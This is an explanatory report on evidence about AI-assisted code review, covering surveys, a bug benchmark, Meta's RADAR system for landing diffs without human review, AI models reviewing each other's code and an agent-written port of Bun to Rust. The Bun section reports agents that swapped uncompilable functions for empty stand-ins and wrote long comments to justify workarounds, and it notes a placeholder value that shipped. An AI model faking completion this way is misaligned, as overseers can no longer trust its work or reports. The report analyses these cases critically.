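People who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues compared reported difficulty with four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty. People who had used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty.

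Reviews can get faster while the queue gets longer. If a tool cuts the time per PR by 30% and the number of PRs doubles, the reviewer has 1.4 times as much work as before, so she would truthfully say that she was faster and further behind. A colleague without the tool would have twice as much work as before and should report even more difficulty, but the survey didn't find that. Newman and colleagues suggest that reviewers with the heaviest loads are the ones who turn to AI, which would hide a real benefit, just as people who take painkillers report more pain than people who don't. A fair comparison group is also hard to find because 82% of respondents had used AI for review. The result shows that the tools haven't saved enough time to remove the problem, but they may still save some.

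The claim about quality deserves more caution. In the same survey, 54% said the AI comments missed an important issue at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't read the PR closely enough themselves after relying on AI. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more problems but no more of the planted ones. A reviewer could easily mistake a longer list of comments for a better review, so tests with known bugs are a better measure of what the tools catch than reviewers' opinions are.

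### What reviewers find helpful

Newman and colleagues asked which remedies people had used or seen, and which two had helped most.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own PR before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
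| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require PRs to be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
| Block PRs above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Provide training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

Self-review by authors also ranked first in a separate list of ways to use AI in review, with 69% of respondents having used or seen it. It moves work to the author, who can fix the code immediately and may have to find out what the agent did. One engineering manager asked his team to run a review agent before submitting, then ran it again on the finished PR to check whether they had.

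Self-review is less useful if the author only forwards the agent's objections to another agent. Newman and colleagues still recommend making self-review compulsory, but they doubt it will be enough to free reviewers for higher-level concerns, because authors and reviewers see a change differently.

The ranking also favours common remedies, since people could only pick ones they had come across. Among those who knew of each remedy, about two-thirds put self-review in their top two, about 60% chose size limits, and about a third chose assigning more people or hours. Roughly 80% of those who knew of training chose it, although they numbered fewer than 80. These ratings come from people who had adopted a remedy or watched colleagues do so, and Newman and colleagues say that reported helpfulness isn't proof of effectiveness. Nobody measured whether teams that blocked large PRs missed fewer defects.

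### Who does the checking

Open-source maintainers often review code from strangers, whereas employees review colleagues who have to answer for their work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited largely through open-source projects. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored PRs. 78% said they had more PRs to review since AI-authored PRs became common, and 61% considered low-effort AI-generated PRs from newcomers a problem, though only 26% called them a major one.

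The survey asked respondents how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it passed its automated checks, first for changes written by people and then for AI-generated ones.

| Type of change | Likely to accept, written by a person | Likely to accept, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 80% | 62% |
| Refactoring that shouldn't change behaviour | 52% | 20% |
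| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap was widest for refactoring, where the reviewer has to take the author's word that nothing else changed. Few reviewers would accept security-sensitive code without an explanation, whoever wrote it. The paper treats the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation. Reviewers who have just rated a person's refactoring are likely to notice that the next question is about AI and adjust their answers.

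The most common reason respondents gave for putting off reading an AI-authored PR was a vague, generic description (65%), followed by a very large change that the author hadn't broken up (51%) and missing tests where behaviour had changed (51%). Only 19% applied the same entry requirements to everyone.

Much of the irritation was about uneven effort. One respondent called it unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The paper's term for the explaining, testing and ownership that an author leaves to the reviewer is reviewability debt. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about effort, 57% said they put more into a review when the author had visibly worked on the change. About 45% treated a PR that seemed to come straight from a prompt as something to audit, with less teaching and discussion. Reviewers who audit might find more defects because they trust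 the code less, or fewer because they want to finish, and the survey can't show which.

These reviewers say they are stricter with AI than records of actual reviews suggest. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers treated AI-authored PRs much like others, and the GitHub reviewers Yu and colleagues followed grew more lenient with agents. Respondents may be describing the reviewers they would like to be, a risk the paper acknowledges. The sample also leans toward strict reviewers. The researchers collected 3,873 email addresses and received 261 responses, some of them through LinkedIn, so fewer than 7% of the addresses produced a response. Maintainers who are fed up with AI-generated PRs had more reason than others to answer a questionnaire about them.

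### Opinions from blogs and Reddit

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* drew a random sample of 3,100 documents from a much larger collection of practitioners' blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. An AI model read each document in three roles, one neutral, one looking for harm to code review and one looking for benefits, and attached short labels to the passages that supported them. About 2,700 of the documents received labels. The researchers then searched the labels and quotations by hand to build a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links between them.

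Most of the links are testable causal claims. A heavier load leads to shallower reading, so reviewers miss more defects. The load also wears down motivation, which makes the reading shallower still. Code that looks clean and professional has a similar effect because, as one source put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Suspicion of AI-written code makes reviewers read more carefully, which takes more time. Reviewers who skim also learn less about the codebase and so become worse at reviewing it, which creates a vicious circle.

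The diagram is useful for planning experiments. For instance, a study that compares AI-authored with human-authored PRs should record how polished each PR looks and how suspicious its reviewers are, or the two effects may cancel out. The diagram can't show how common any of these experiences is, and the paper presents it as a theory to test. People who write publicly about AI tend to be early adopters with strong views, and some of them sell review tools. Some of the posts may themselves be AI-generated. Repeated claims add little evidence, because a hundred posts about reviewers rubber-stamping PRs may all go back to a few widely shared complaints.

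The researchers turned to practitioners after struggling to interpret their own analysis of public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent-written PRs that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for PRs written by people. They contrasted this with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers became more lenient. Both could be true if more PRs were reviewed but each review became less strict. The answer to whether agents' PRs got less independent review also reversed depending on whether the researchers counted the developer who launched the agent as a reviewer or as the author.

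### Defects that nobody noticed

In the Microsoft survey, only the answers about code that looked right but was subtly wrong come close to addressing defects. Among respondents, 40% reported seeing such code more often and 26% less often. But a reviewer can report only the errors that she or someone else eventually found. Suppose the PRs she reads used to contain 10 subtle errors a month and she caught 5. If they now contain 20 and she still catches 5, she will report no change, although she now misses 15 instead of 5. If she is rushed and catches only 3, she will report an improvement.

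One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the merge. Such stories show that defects escape review, but people are more likely to remember dramatic cases.

Reviewers are also poor judges of their own attention. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, most participants didn't notice that the order of the files affected what they found.

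A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that many reviewers know their reading is incomplete. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports responses from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Some 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before the merge. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. So a company could truthfully say that people review nearly all of its AI-generated code even if few of them could explain it.

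In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that reviewers can't cope. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* has a similar headline, that 76% of developers can't verify AI-written code fast enough, and Sonar also sells tools for checking code. The LeadDev sample also included managers, who probably know more about delivery dates than about how closely anyone read a particular PR. The figures on partial understanding are more believable than those on bottlenecks, because partial understanding is embarrassing to admit.

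Only 22% of the respondents said their organisations tracked escaped defects. Most of the others had no records they could use to check their impression that reviews were getting better or worse.

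## Tests of automated review and of sorting changes by risk

Teams that don't track escaped defects can't tell whether an automated reviewer is catching defects. Tests with known bugs give a better idea of what it catches. Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from 1,000 bugs in 98 popular open-source projects and paired each bug with the PR that introduced it. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only afterwards.

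To find the first half, the researchers collected review comments that had led authors to change their code. They sampled 8,639 of these discussions and had an AI model discard those that weren't about bugs, such as comments on style, naming or tests. This left 865, about a tenth, which fits the earlier finding that few review comments concern defects. For the second half, they used the SZZ algorithm to trace later bug fixes back to the PRs that introduced the bugs, and dropped cases with vague bug reports, which left 689. They took 500 bugs from each set. When they checked 40 at random, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have found from the information available.

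An agent taking the test gets a copy of the project as it stood before the change, along with the PR's title, description and changed lines. Nobody tells the agent that there is a bug. It can search the project and run code, and it lists the problems it finds in order of severity. Three AI models from different companies compare each listed problem with the known bug, and the majority decides whether they match. The main score is the share of known bugs that appear among the first five problems an agent lists.

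| Model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Average | Comments per PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 2.9 |

The 64.2% is the most encouraging result here, because all of those bugs had passed whatever review the project gave them. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. But the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually reported and that SZZ could trace, so it probably includes few missing security checks whose fixes only add lines.

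The best average rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, partly because the models wrote more comments. Opus 5 wrote nearly three times as many as Opus 4.6, which seldom used all five of its chances to name the bug. If only the first comment counted, the average would have risen from 36.2% to 42.3%. The models also improved. When the researchers prompted Opus 4.8 to report more problems, it wrote 4.7 comments per PR and found 64% of the bugs, still fewer than Opus 5.

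### Bugs found and false alarms

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. The judges check only whether a comment matches the known bug, so neither a correct warning about a second bug nor a mistaken claim affects the score. Every PR in the test also contains a bug, unlike in ordinary work. Suppose that 10 of a team's 100 PRs contain a serious bug, and an agent identifies 7 of these bugs while writing six comments on every PR. Only 7 of the 600 comments then point to a serious bug. If most of the others are unhelpful, people may stop reading the comments before they have seen all 7.

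Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This averages 100% for the first half, which people caught by definition, and the agent's 64.2% for the second. The estimate assumes that reviewers with the agent's comments would still find everything they found without them. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who started from a tool's list searched less on their own. If reviewers relied on the agent entirely, the figure would fall to the agent's 71.9%.

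The researchers also found that people were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. This could be due to how the researchers collected the bugs. Users rarely file bug reports about code that is hard to maintain, so nearly all the recorded problems of that kind would come from reviewers. Severe bugs that reviewers miss are much more likely to be reported later.

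### Where agents miss bugs

Agents, like people, find fewer bugs in larger changes. An increase of one standard deviation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.59, which would lower a detection rate of 72% to about 60%. Agents also had more trouble finding bugs in PRs that mixed several kinds of file. Limited attention could explain the effect of size, but a larger PR also gives an agent more to comment on, so the known bug may drop out of its top five comments.

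The researchers ran the same test on 800 bugs from two very large private repositories at one company, where scores fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 22.8% in the private code. This difference explained only about a fifth of the gap in scores. Much of the rest may be due to the agents' lack of project knowledge, which developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues cited as one reason for incorrect AI comments. The models may also have seen the open-source projects during training, including some of the later fixes, which would make the public scores too high.

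Agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs but named the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of them. In one PR to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the PR description both described what it was supposed to do. Coding agents now write many PR descriptions, and a confident description of code that doesn't work can mislead automated reviewers as well as human ones.

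An AI reviewer can also describe a bug and still approve the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong, and some of the reviews did this. Such an approval does little harm if a person reads the review, but could do a lot if the agent's verdict decides whether to merge. The rejections were easier to trust because 216 of the 232 included a reproduction, such as an input and the wrong output it produced, which a person can check quickly.

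### How Meta decides which changes people can skip

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews some of Meta's diffs and can merge ("land") them without a human reviewer. Over a year, significant lines of code per human-landed diff had risen by 105.9% and monthly diffs per developer by 51%. If both figures cover the same diffs, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in diffs. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

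A diff goes through five steps:

1. RADAR checks whether the diff is eligible. A person's diff qualifies only if the author has a suitable job and belongs to a team rota for handling failures. Many AI-written diffs come from runbooks, which are prepared prompts for a particular kind of change, such as deleting unused code. A runbook qualifies if its diffs have caused no production incidents in 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Diffs that touch open-source code, or code subject to US financial-reporting law, go to people.
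2. A machine learning model, the Diff Risk Score, ranks the diff by how likely it is to cause a production incident. By default, a person's diff continues only if it is among the safest 5%. For runbooks the limit is the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if they have a strong record.
3. A language model reads the code and sorts each change into safe kinds, such as added tests or formatting, and risky ones, such as a possible logic error or security weakness. The diff passes only if everything in it is safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
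4. Meta's automatic builds and tests have to give acceptable results.
5. A bot's diff lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A person's diff can land immediately and get a human review afterwards, or none at all if it meets stricter criteria.

A diff that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. Programs that make the same mechanical edit throughout the codebase can skip the second and third steps, because Meta approves the program instead of each diff. Managers can change the risk limits for their own part of the company, and one organisation barely uses the score for bots' diffs.

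### What a risk score leaves unread

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If a company used this setting on 1,000 changes, 10 of which would cause an incident, and its reviewers read only the flagged ones, they would read 100 changes and skip 4 of the 10 that would cause incidents.

| | Flagged and read | Unread | Total |
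|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Changes that would cause an incident | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Share that would cause an incident | 6% | 0.44% | 1% |

Reviewers can catch at most 6 of the 10 bad changes, because the other 4 are among the 900 changes that nobody reads. If they find half of the bad changes they read, they catch 3 and 7 get through. If they read all 1,000 changes and found half of the bad ones, they would catch 5.

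Sorting catches more bad changes than full review only if having less to read raises reviewers' detection rate by more than two-thirds, for example from 50% to over 83%, or from 30% to over 50%. The second increase seems possible for a team so overloaded that it skims everything. Bad changes are also more common in the flagged group, at 1 in 17 instead of 1 in 100, and the luggage-screening experiments suggest that this helps people find them. Even if sorting catches slightly fewer bad changes, reviewers read only a tenth as much. A random tenth of the changes would contain only 1 of the 10 bad ones on average.

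RADAR's actual limits are stricter than the one in this example, so fewer bad changes should pass and more diffs go to people. But the score mainly predicts production incidents, and stricter limits don't change that. A vulnerability that no attacker has used yet has caused no incident, so a model trained on past incidents can learn little from it.

### Why RADAR's diffs cause fewer incidents

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, and at its peak it reviewed about 25,000 a day. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other diffs.

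These ratios are almost no evidence of how well RADAR reviews code, because RADAR picks diffs that are unlikely to cause trouble. In the example above, unread changes were already more than 13 times less likely to cause an incident than flagged ones before any review. RADAR selects more strictly than that, and it also avoids sensitive code and favours sources with a clean record. The diffs it rejects go into the comparison group, which makes that group look worse.

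If 50,000 routine diffs would cause 1 incident and 50,000 ordinary ones would cause 50, a system that approved every routine diff without reading it would also have a fiftieth of the incident rate. The smaller gap in reverts fits this explanation. The risk score mainly predicts incidents, so choosing diffs by score should lower incidents more than reverts.

Part of the gap may also come from how Meta counted. The paper gives both rates as shares of the diffs RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR didn't land. Some of those probably never landed at all, so they couldn't have been reverted.

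Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random and that their estimates aren't causal. They say safety didn't get worse when Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, but they report revert and incident rates only for the whole period, so readers can't compare the rates before and after the change. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that diffs reviewed by people took several times as long.

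According to a footnote, experts went through the incidents by hand and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer wouldn't have caught them. If that is right, skipping human review did no harm in those cases, but this is the experts' judgement, and the paper doesn't describe how they reached it.

Meta could test this by having human reviewers check a random tenth of the diffs that RADAR approves and counting the serious defects they find. Without such a test, the results show only that a large company can land hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen diffs without human review and have relatively few incidents. This is useful because each of those diffs would otherwise have taken up a reviewer's time.

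### When AI reviews AI-written code

In both RADAR and the company that He and colleagues studied, where automated review spread to 84% of PRs, AI models often review code that other AI models wrote. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their mistakes are independent, both miss 9%, but if they always miss the same bugs, the figure stays at 30%. Similarly, a model that wrote a bug because it misunderstood a rule may misunderstand it again when reviewing the code.

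Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 248,641 agent-written PRs that received at least one AI review, or 8.8% of the agent-written PRs they identified. In 208,145 of them, a product reviewed its own work. GitHub Copilot wrote about 80% of these, and OpenAI's Codex wrote most of the rest. The researchers say they can't test for shared failures, because different products may use the same underlying model and the data don't identify the models or list the actual bugs. People may also have reviewed some of these PRs.

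*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the idea more directly with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the pieces were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Song, who worked alone, excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The records for the other same-model reviews had no raw output to check the findings against.

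If shared blind spots were the main problem, a model should gain little from reviewing its own code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review both their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run code, and had to return a finished program. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

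| Author of the draft | No review | Claude reviewed | GPT-5.5 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 did gain from reviewing its own drafts, repairing 21 of its 33 failing programs and breaking 6 that had worked. When it reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee a better review, and the stronger model seems to be the better reviewer whoever wrote the code. When a reviewer is allowed to rewrite code, its false alarms also introduce new bugs.

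Yang and colleagues found similar results with larger groups of agents. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its top-five score by 2.4 points on bugs caught before the merge and 4.6 points on bugs found after it. Combining reviews from three different models raised the score by 1.2 and 3.8 points, respectively. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review.

All of these reviewers had a description of what the code was meant to do, or could work it out. Zietsman (2026) argues that the more serious problem arises when reviewers don't know what the code is meant to do, because they can then only check it against itself. He gave four AI products five functions, each of which broke a rule from a specialised field. One function allowed a medical record to list the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which US coding rules forbid, and all four products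 missed the error in all five attempts. Another swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Google's Gemini caught this every time, while Claude gave the wrong figures as the correct rule in every attempt.

Zietsman's remedy is an executable specification, an example with an expected result that a computer can check. His specifications caught all five bugs, unsurprisingly, since he wrote them to catch those bugs. A more useful result came from a mistake in an earlier test, where the code's documentation stated the rules. He noticed that the AI reviewer was comparing the code with the documentation, so he removed the rules to make the test harder. Writing a rule down where the reviewer will see it may therefore remove some blind spots without a second model.

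These were small experiments with planted bugs, and Zietsman describes them as directional evidence. Their results are consistent with the weak results on private code in CRBugBench, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge from outside the diff. A specification doesn't help with rules that nobody thought to include. Specifications, like tests, are also a weak check when the agent that wrote the code wrote them too.

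### Noise in automated comments

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the comments from CodeRabbit, the popular review tool behind the claim that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many issues. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, meaning that they changed the code or opened a ticket, and the other 7.3% led to a discussion.

Developers dismissed 35.8% of the tool's functional comments as invalid. When they rejected comments about maintainability, it was more often because the comments didn't fit the project's own practices. Busy developers can be wrong to dismiss a warning, but it seems unlikely that most of the functional comments they called invalid pointed to real bugs. Acceptance has risen since the tool's release, so the 35.8% figure may now be lower.

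In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that 45.2% of agent-written GitHub PRs with comments only from automated reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. They attribute the difference to noise in the automated comments. In 59 of 98 abandoned PRs with only automated comments, 30% or less of the comments contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes or security issues.

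The evidence linking noise to abandonment is weak. The researchers didn't calculate the ratio for merged PRs, which may have been just as noisy. People also tend to comment on PRs they want, so a PR that interests nobody will collect only automated comments and then lapse. The word list can also misclassify useful remarks. For example, "This should be greater than or equal to" would point out the discount error in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, but it contains no alarming words.

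The harm from false alarms depends on how a tool's comments are used. When a tool advises reviewers, every false alarm takes someone's time and makes the next warning less believable. In RADAR, a false alarm only sends a diff to a person who would have reviewed it anyway under the old system, so Meta can tolerate an automated reviewer that flags too many diffs. Missed bugs are the greater danger there because no one else may look at the code. A company that adopts an advisory tool for its high CRBugBench score is therefore relying on the measure that matters less for that use.

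### Testing whether people understand the code

Automated review could find more bugs and still leave nobody who understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect this at companies developing the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new component or an experiment, and question the people responsible for it. Those people would answer for all of the work, which might include hundreds of pull requests, however much of it an AI had written.

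The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important part, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer. The auditors would look for signs that staff already understood the work when the team approved it, so that people couldn't pass by cramming.

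The outcome would be a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until its staff could explain it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release at all. Individuals would face no discipline, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

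Auditors would sample the work because they couldn't examine all of it. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

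Seventeen audits a quarter would almost certainly find at least one failure at a company where 25% of the work would fail. A quarter with no failures would be much weaker evidence that the work is good, because a company where 16% of the work would fail would still pass all 17 audits about 5% of the time.

Random sampling is better for detecting poor understanding of code than for finding rare bugs. In the risk-score example, 4 of the 900 unread changes would cause an incident. A random sample of 50 would have about a 20% chance of including any of the 4, and the reviewer would still have to notice the problem. Poor understanding is probably much more common than such bugs in a company where people approve code they haven't read.

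Bodkin and colleagues propose the audits but report no trial of them. A trial would have to show that auditors agree on grades and that work whose authors pass has fewer escaped defects than work whose authors fail. People can explain a design well and still overlook a swapped argument. The audits would also come after the team had approved the code, so they couldn't stop a particular bug from reaching the shared code. Their main effect might be on behaviour, since people who expect to explain their work have a reason to read it first.

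## Case reports of very large AI-written changes

Most changes in the studies so far were short enough for one person to read in a day. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner merged one change that added just over a million lines to Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote the change in 11 days and what he relied on instead of reading every line. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. The agents used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so he had good reasons to present the project as a success. But he reports mistakes, and outsiders can check much of his account because Bun's code is public.

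### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. In Zig, programmers decide when to release memory. If they forget, the program uses more and more of it. If they release it too early or twice, the program can crash or become open to attack. Bun kept having bugs of this kind. The Rust compiler rejects most of these mistakes, except in code marked `unsafe`.

Sumner thinks a port by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He had the agents translate as literally as possible and left improvements for later. The work went as follows:

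1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also recorded how long the program needed each piece of memory.
2. Agents translated 3 of the 1,448 Zig files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the rest. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections.
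4. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They repaired failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

At API prices, the work before the merge cost about $165,000.

*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, one person's analysis of the project's commit log, found that commits typically landed nine seconds apart, which left far too little time to compile the code in between. Sumner had forbidden the agents to run the compiler during that stage because it slowed everything down, which explains what the analysis presents as a paradox. The analysis also traces 88 of the nearly 6,800 commits to Sumner's own computer.

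### How long a person would need

At 400 lines an hour, in the middle of SmartBear's recommended range, one person would need most of a working year to read the Zig source alone.

| Material | Lines | Hours | Forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zig source | 535,496 | About 1,340 | 33 |
| Rust code added | 1,009,272 | About 2,520 | 63 |
| Both versions, side by side | 1,544,768 | About 3,860 | 97 |

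Reading just the Rust during the 11 days would have taken 29 people eight hours a day. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take one person more than three hours to read.

A reviewer had less to judge than the line count suggests, because a literal translation involves few design decisions. But she would have to compare the whole translation with the original, and most of the mistakes that got through were in places where the two looked alike.

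### What stood in for reading

Bun's test suite did most of the checking. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the original code and the port. On one Linux system the suite made 1.39 million checks. Sumner says nobody deleted or skipped any tests, and that he confirmed they were running. Because most of these tests existed before the port, they were a more independent check than tests an agent writes for its own code.

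When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Some also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the behaviour stopped within hours. This let him correct a whole class of mistakes without reading every instance, but only because he was watching the output.

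Each reviewing agent saw the changed lines without the author's reasoning and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a pipe to a library that would close it slightly later, but Rust freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake. Sumner says the agents caught many such bugs, but he doesn't say how many or how often they raised false alarms, so we can't calculate a detection rate. Every reviewer was also Claude, so they may have been more likely to miss the same errors.

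In his own review, Sumner checked that the agents were catching differences between the two versions and following the guides. He also read "a lot of the code" side by side, but did not say how much. A person other than the author reviewed this change only if the agents, rather than Sumner, are considered the author.

### The defects that surfaced

Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the Zig version to the Rust one and says the team has fixed them all. Each had passed the compiler, the reviewing agents and the full test suite. He explains four in detail.

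| What broke | Cause | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Live page updates during development, in some React projects | Zig runs the code inside an `assert`, but Rust drops the code inside a `debug_assert!` from release builds | A reader who knew both languages, or a test of this case on a release build |
| Reading some text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig helper ignored the last byte, but the Rust function stopped the program | A test with an odd number of bytes |
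| Projects with more than 270,272 long file names in memory | An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code had used 2,048 | A reader, since a comment said the value was a stand-in |
| Package names in an update menu, which gained a stray "r" | The Zig version processed colour markers before inserting the names, and the Rust version did so afterwards | A test of the printed text |

Missing the placeholder was the clearest failure of review, because the code was marked as unfinished. The odd-byte error mainly reflects a gap in the tests, since few people would notice it by reading the code unless they knew how both functions treated a leftover byte.

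The placeholder also exposed an older bug. The Zig code had an off-by-one index, which the agents copied and neither the tests nor the reviewers caught. A reviewer who checks that a translation matches the original will also approve the original's bugs. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of a block of memory, whereas the Rust version stopped, so the switch to Rust limited the harm.

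Nineteen regressions in a million lines is one for every 53,000 lines, which would be an excellent result if it were the final count. Later records suggest that it wasn't:

- The day after the merge, a user opened an issue reporting that the code failed basic checks with Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust programs, according to wiggels-dev.pages.dev's *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior*. Undefined behaviour means operations whose effect the language doesn't specify, so a program may work today and fail after the next compilation. The issue said that even code outside the `unsafe` sections could trigger it, which Rust is supposed to prevent.
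- Two days after the merge, Sumner committed fixes for 36 security problems that attackers could potentially reach. *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), an unofficial digest of Bun's changes, doesn't say whether the port had introduced them or the Zig version already had them.
- In September, Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 labelled 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0, the first stable release in Rust. For example, some web requests with short time limits gave up too early.

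The 15 regressions may be unrelated to the port, because version 1.4 also fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features, according to Bun's announcement. If the port caused all 15, the known total would be 34 instead of 19. Version 1.4.2 came out a day after 1.4.1 to fix two more regressions. Bun traces at least one of them to 1.4.1, so the team was also introducing bugs in ordinary work.

The undefined behaviour is the most instructive case for review. Tests are poor at finding it because the program often produces the right answer anyway, and a person would have to read the `unsafe` sections very carefully to find it. An existing tool found it within a day. Sumner says Miri now runs automatically on a growing part of the code, and that about 4% of the Rust code is in `unsafe` sections, which still depend on someone getting them right.

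### What the port improved, and who tested it first

The port also removed bugs. Sumner counts 128 that people can reproduce in the last Zig version but not in 1.4.0, though the count includes fixes made after the merge. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, ran the same script on the Zig and Rust versions. Memory use passed 900 MiB after roughly 96 repetitions on the Zig version but stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version. This is better evidence than a count of fixes because it is a direct comparison by an outside company.

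The merged code first went into Bun's canary builds, early versions for people willing to test them. Claude Code started using the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the published program. He noted on 19 July that Bun still hadn't put the port into a stable release, so a large group of users was running it for at least a month before the stable version came out.

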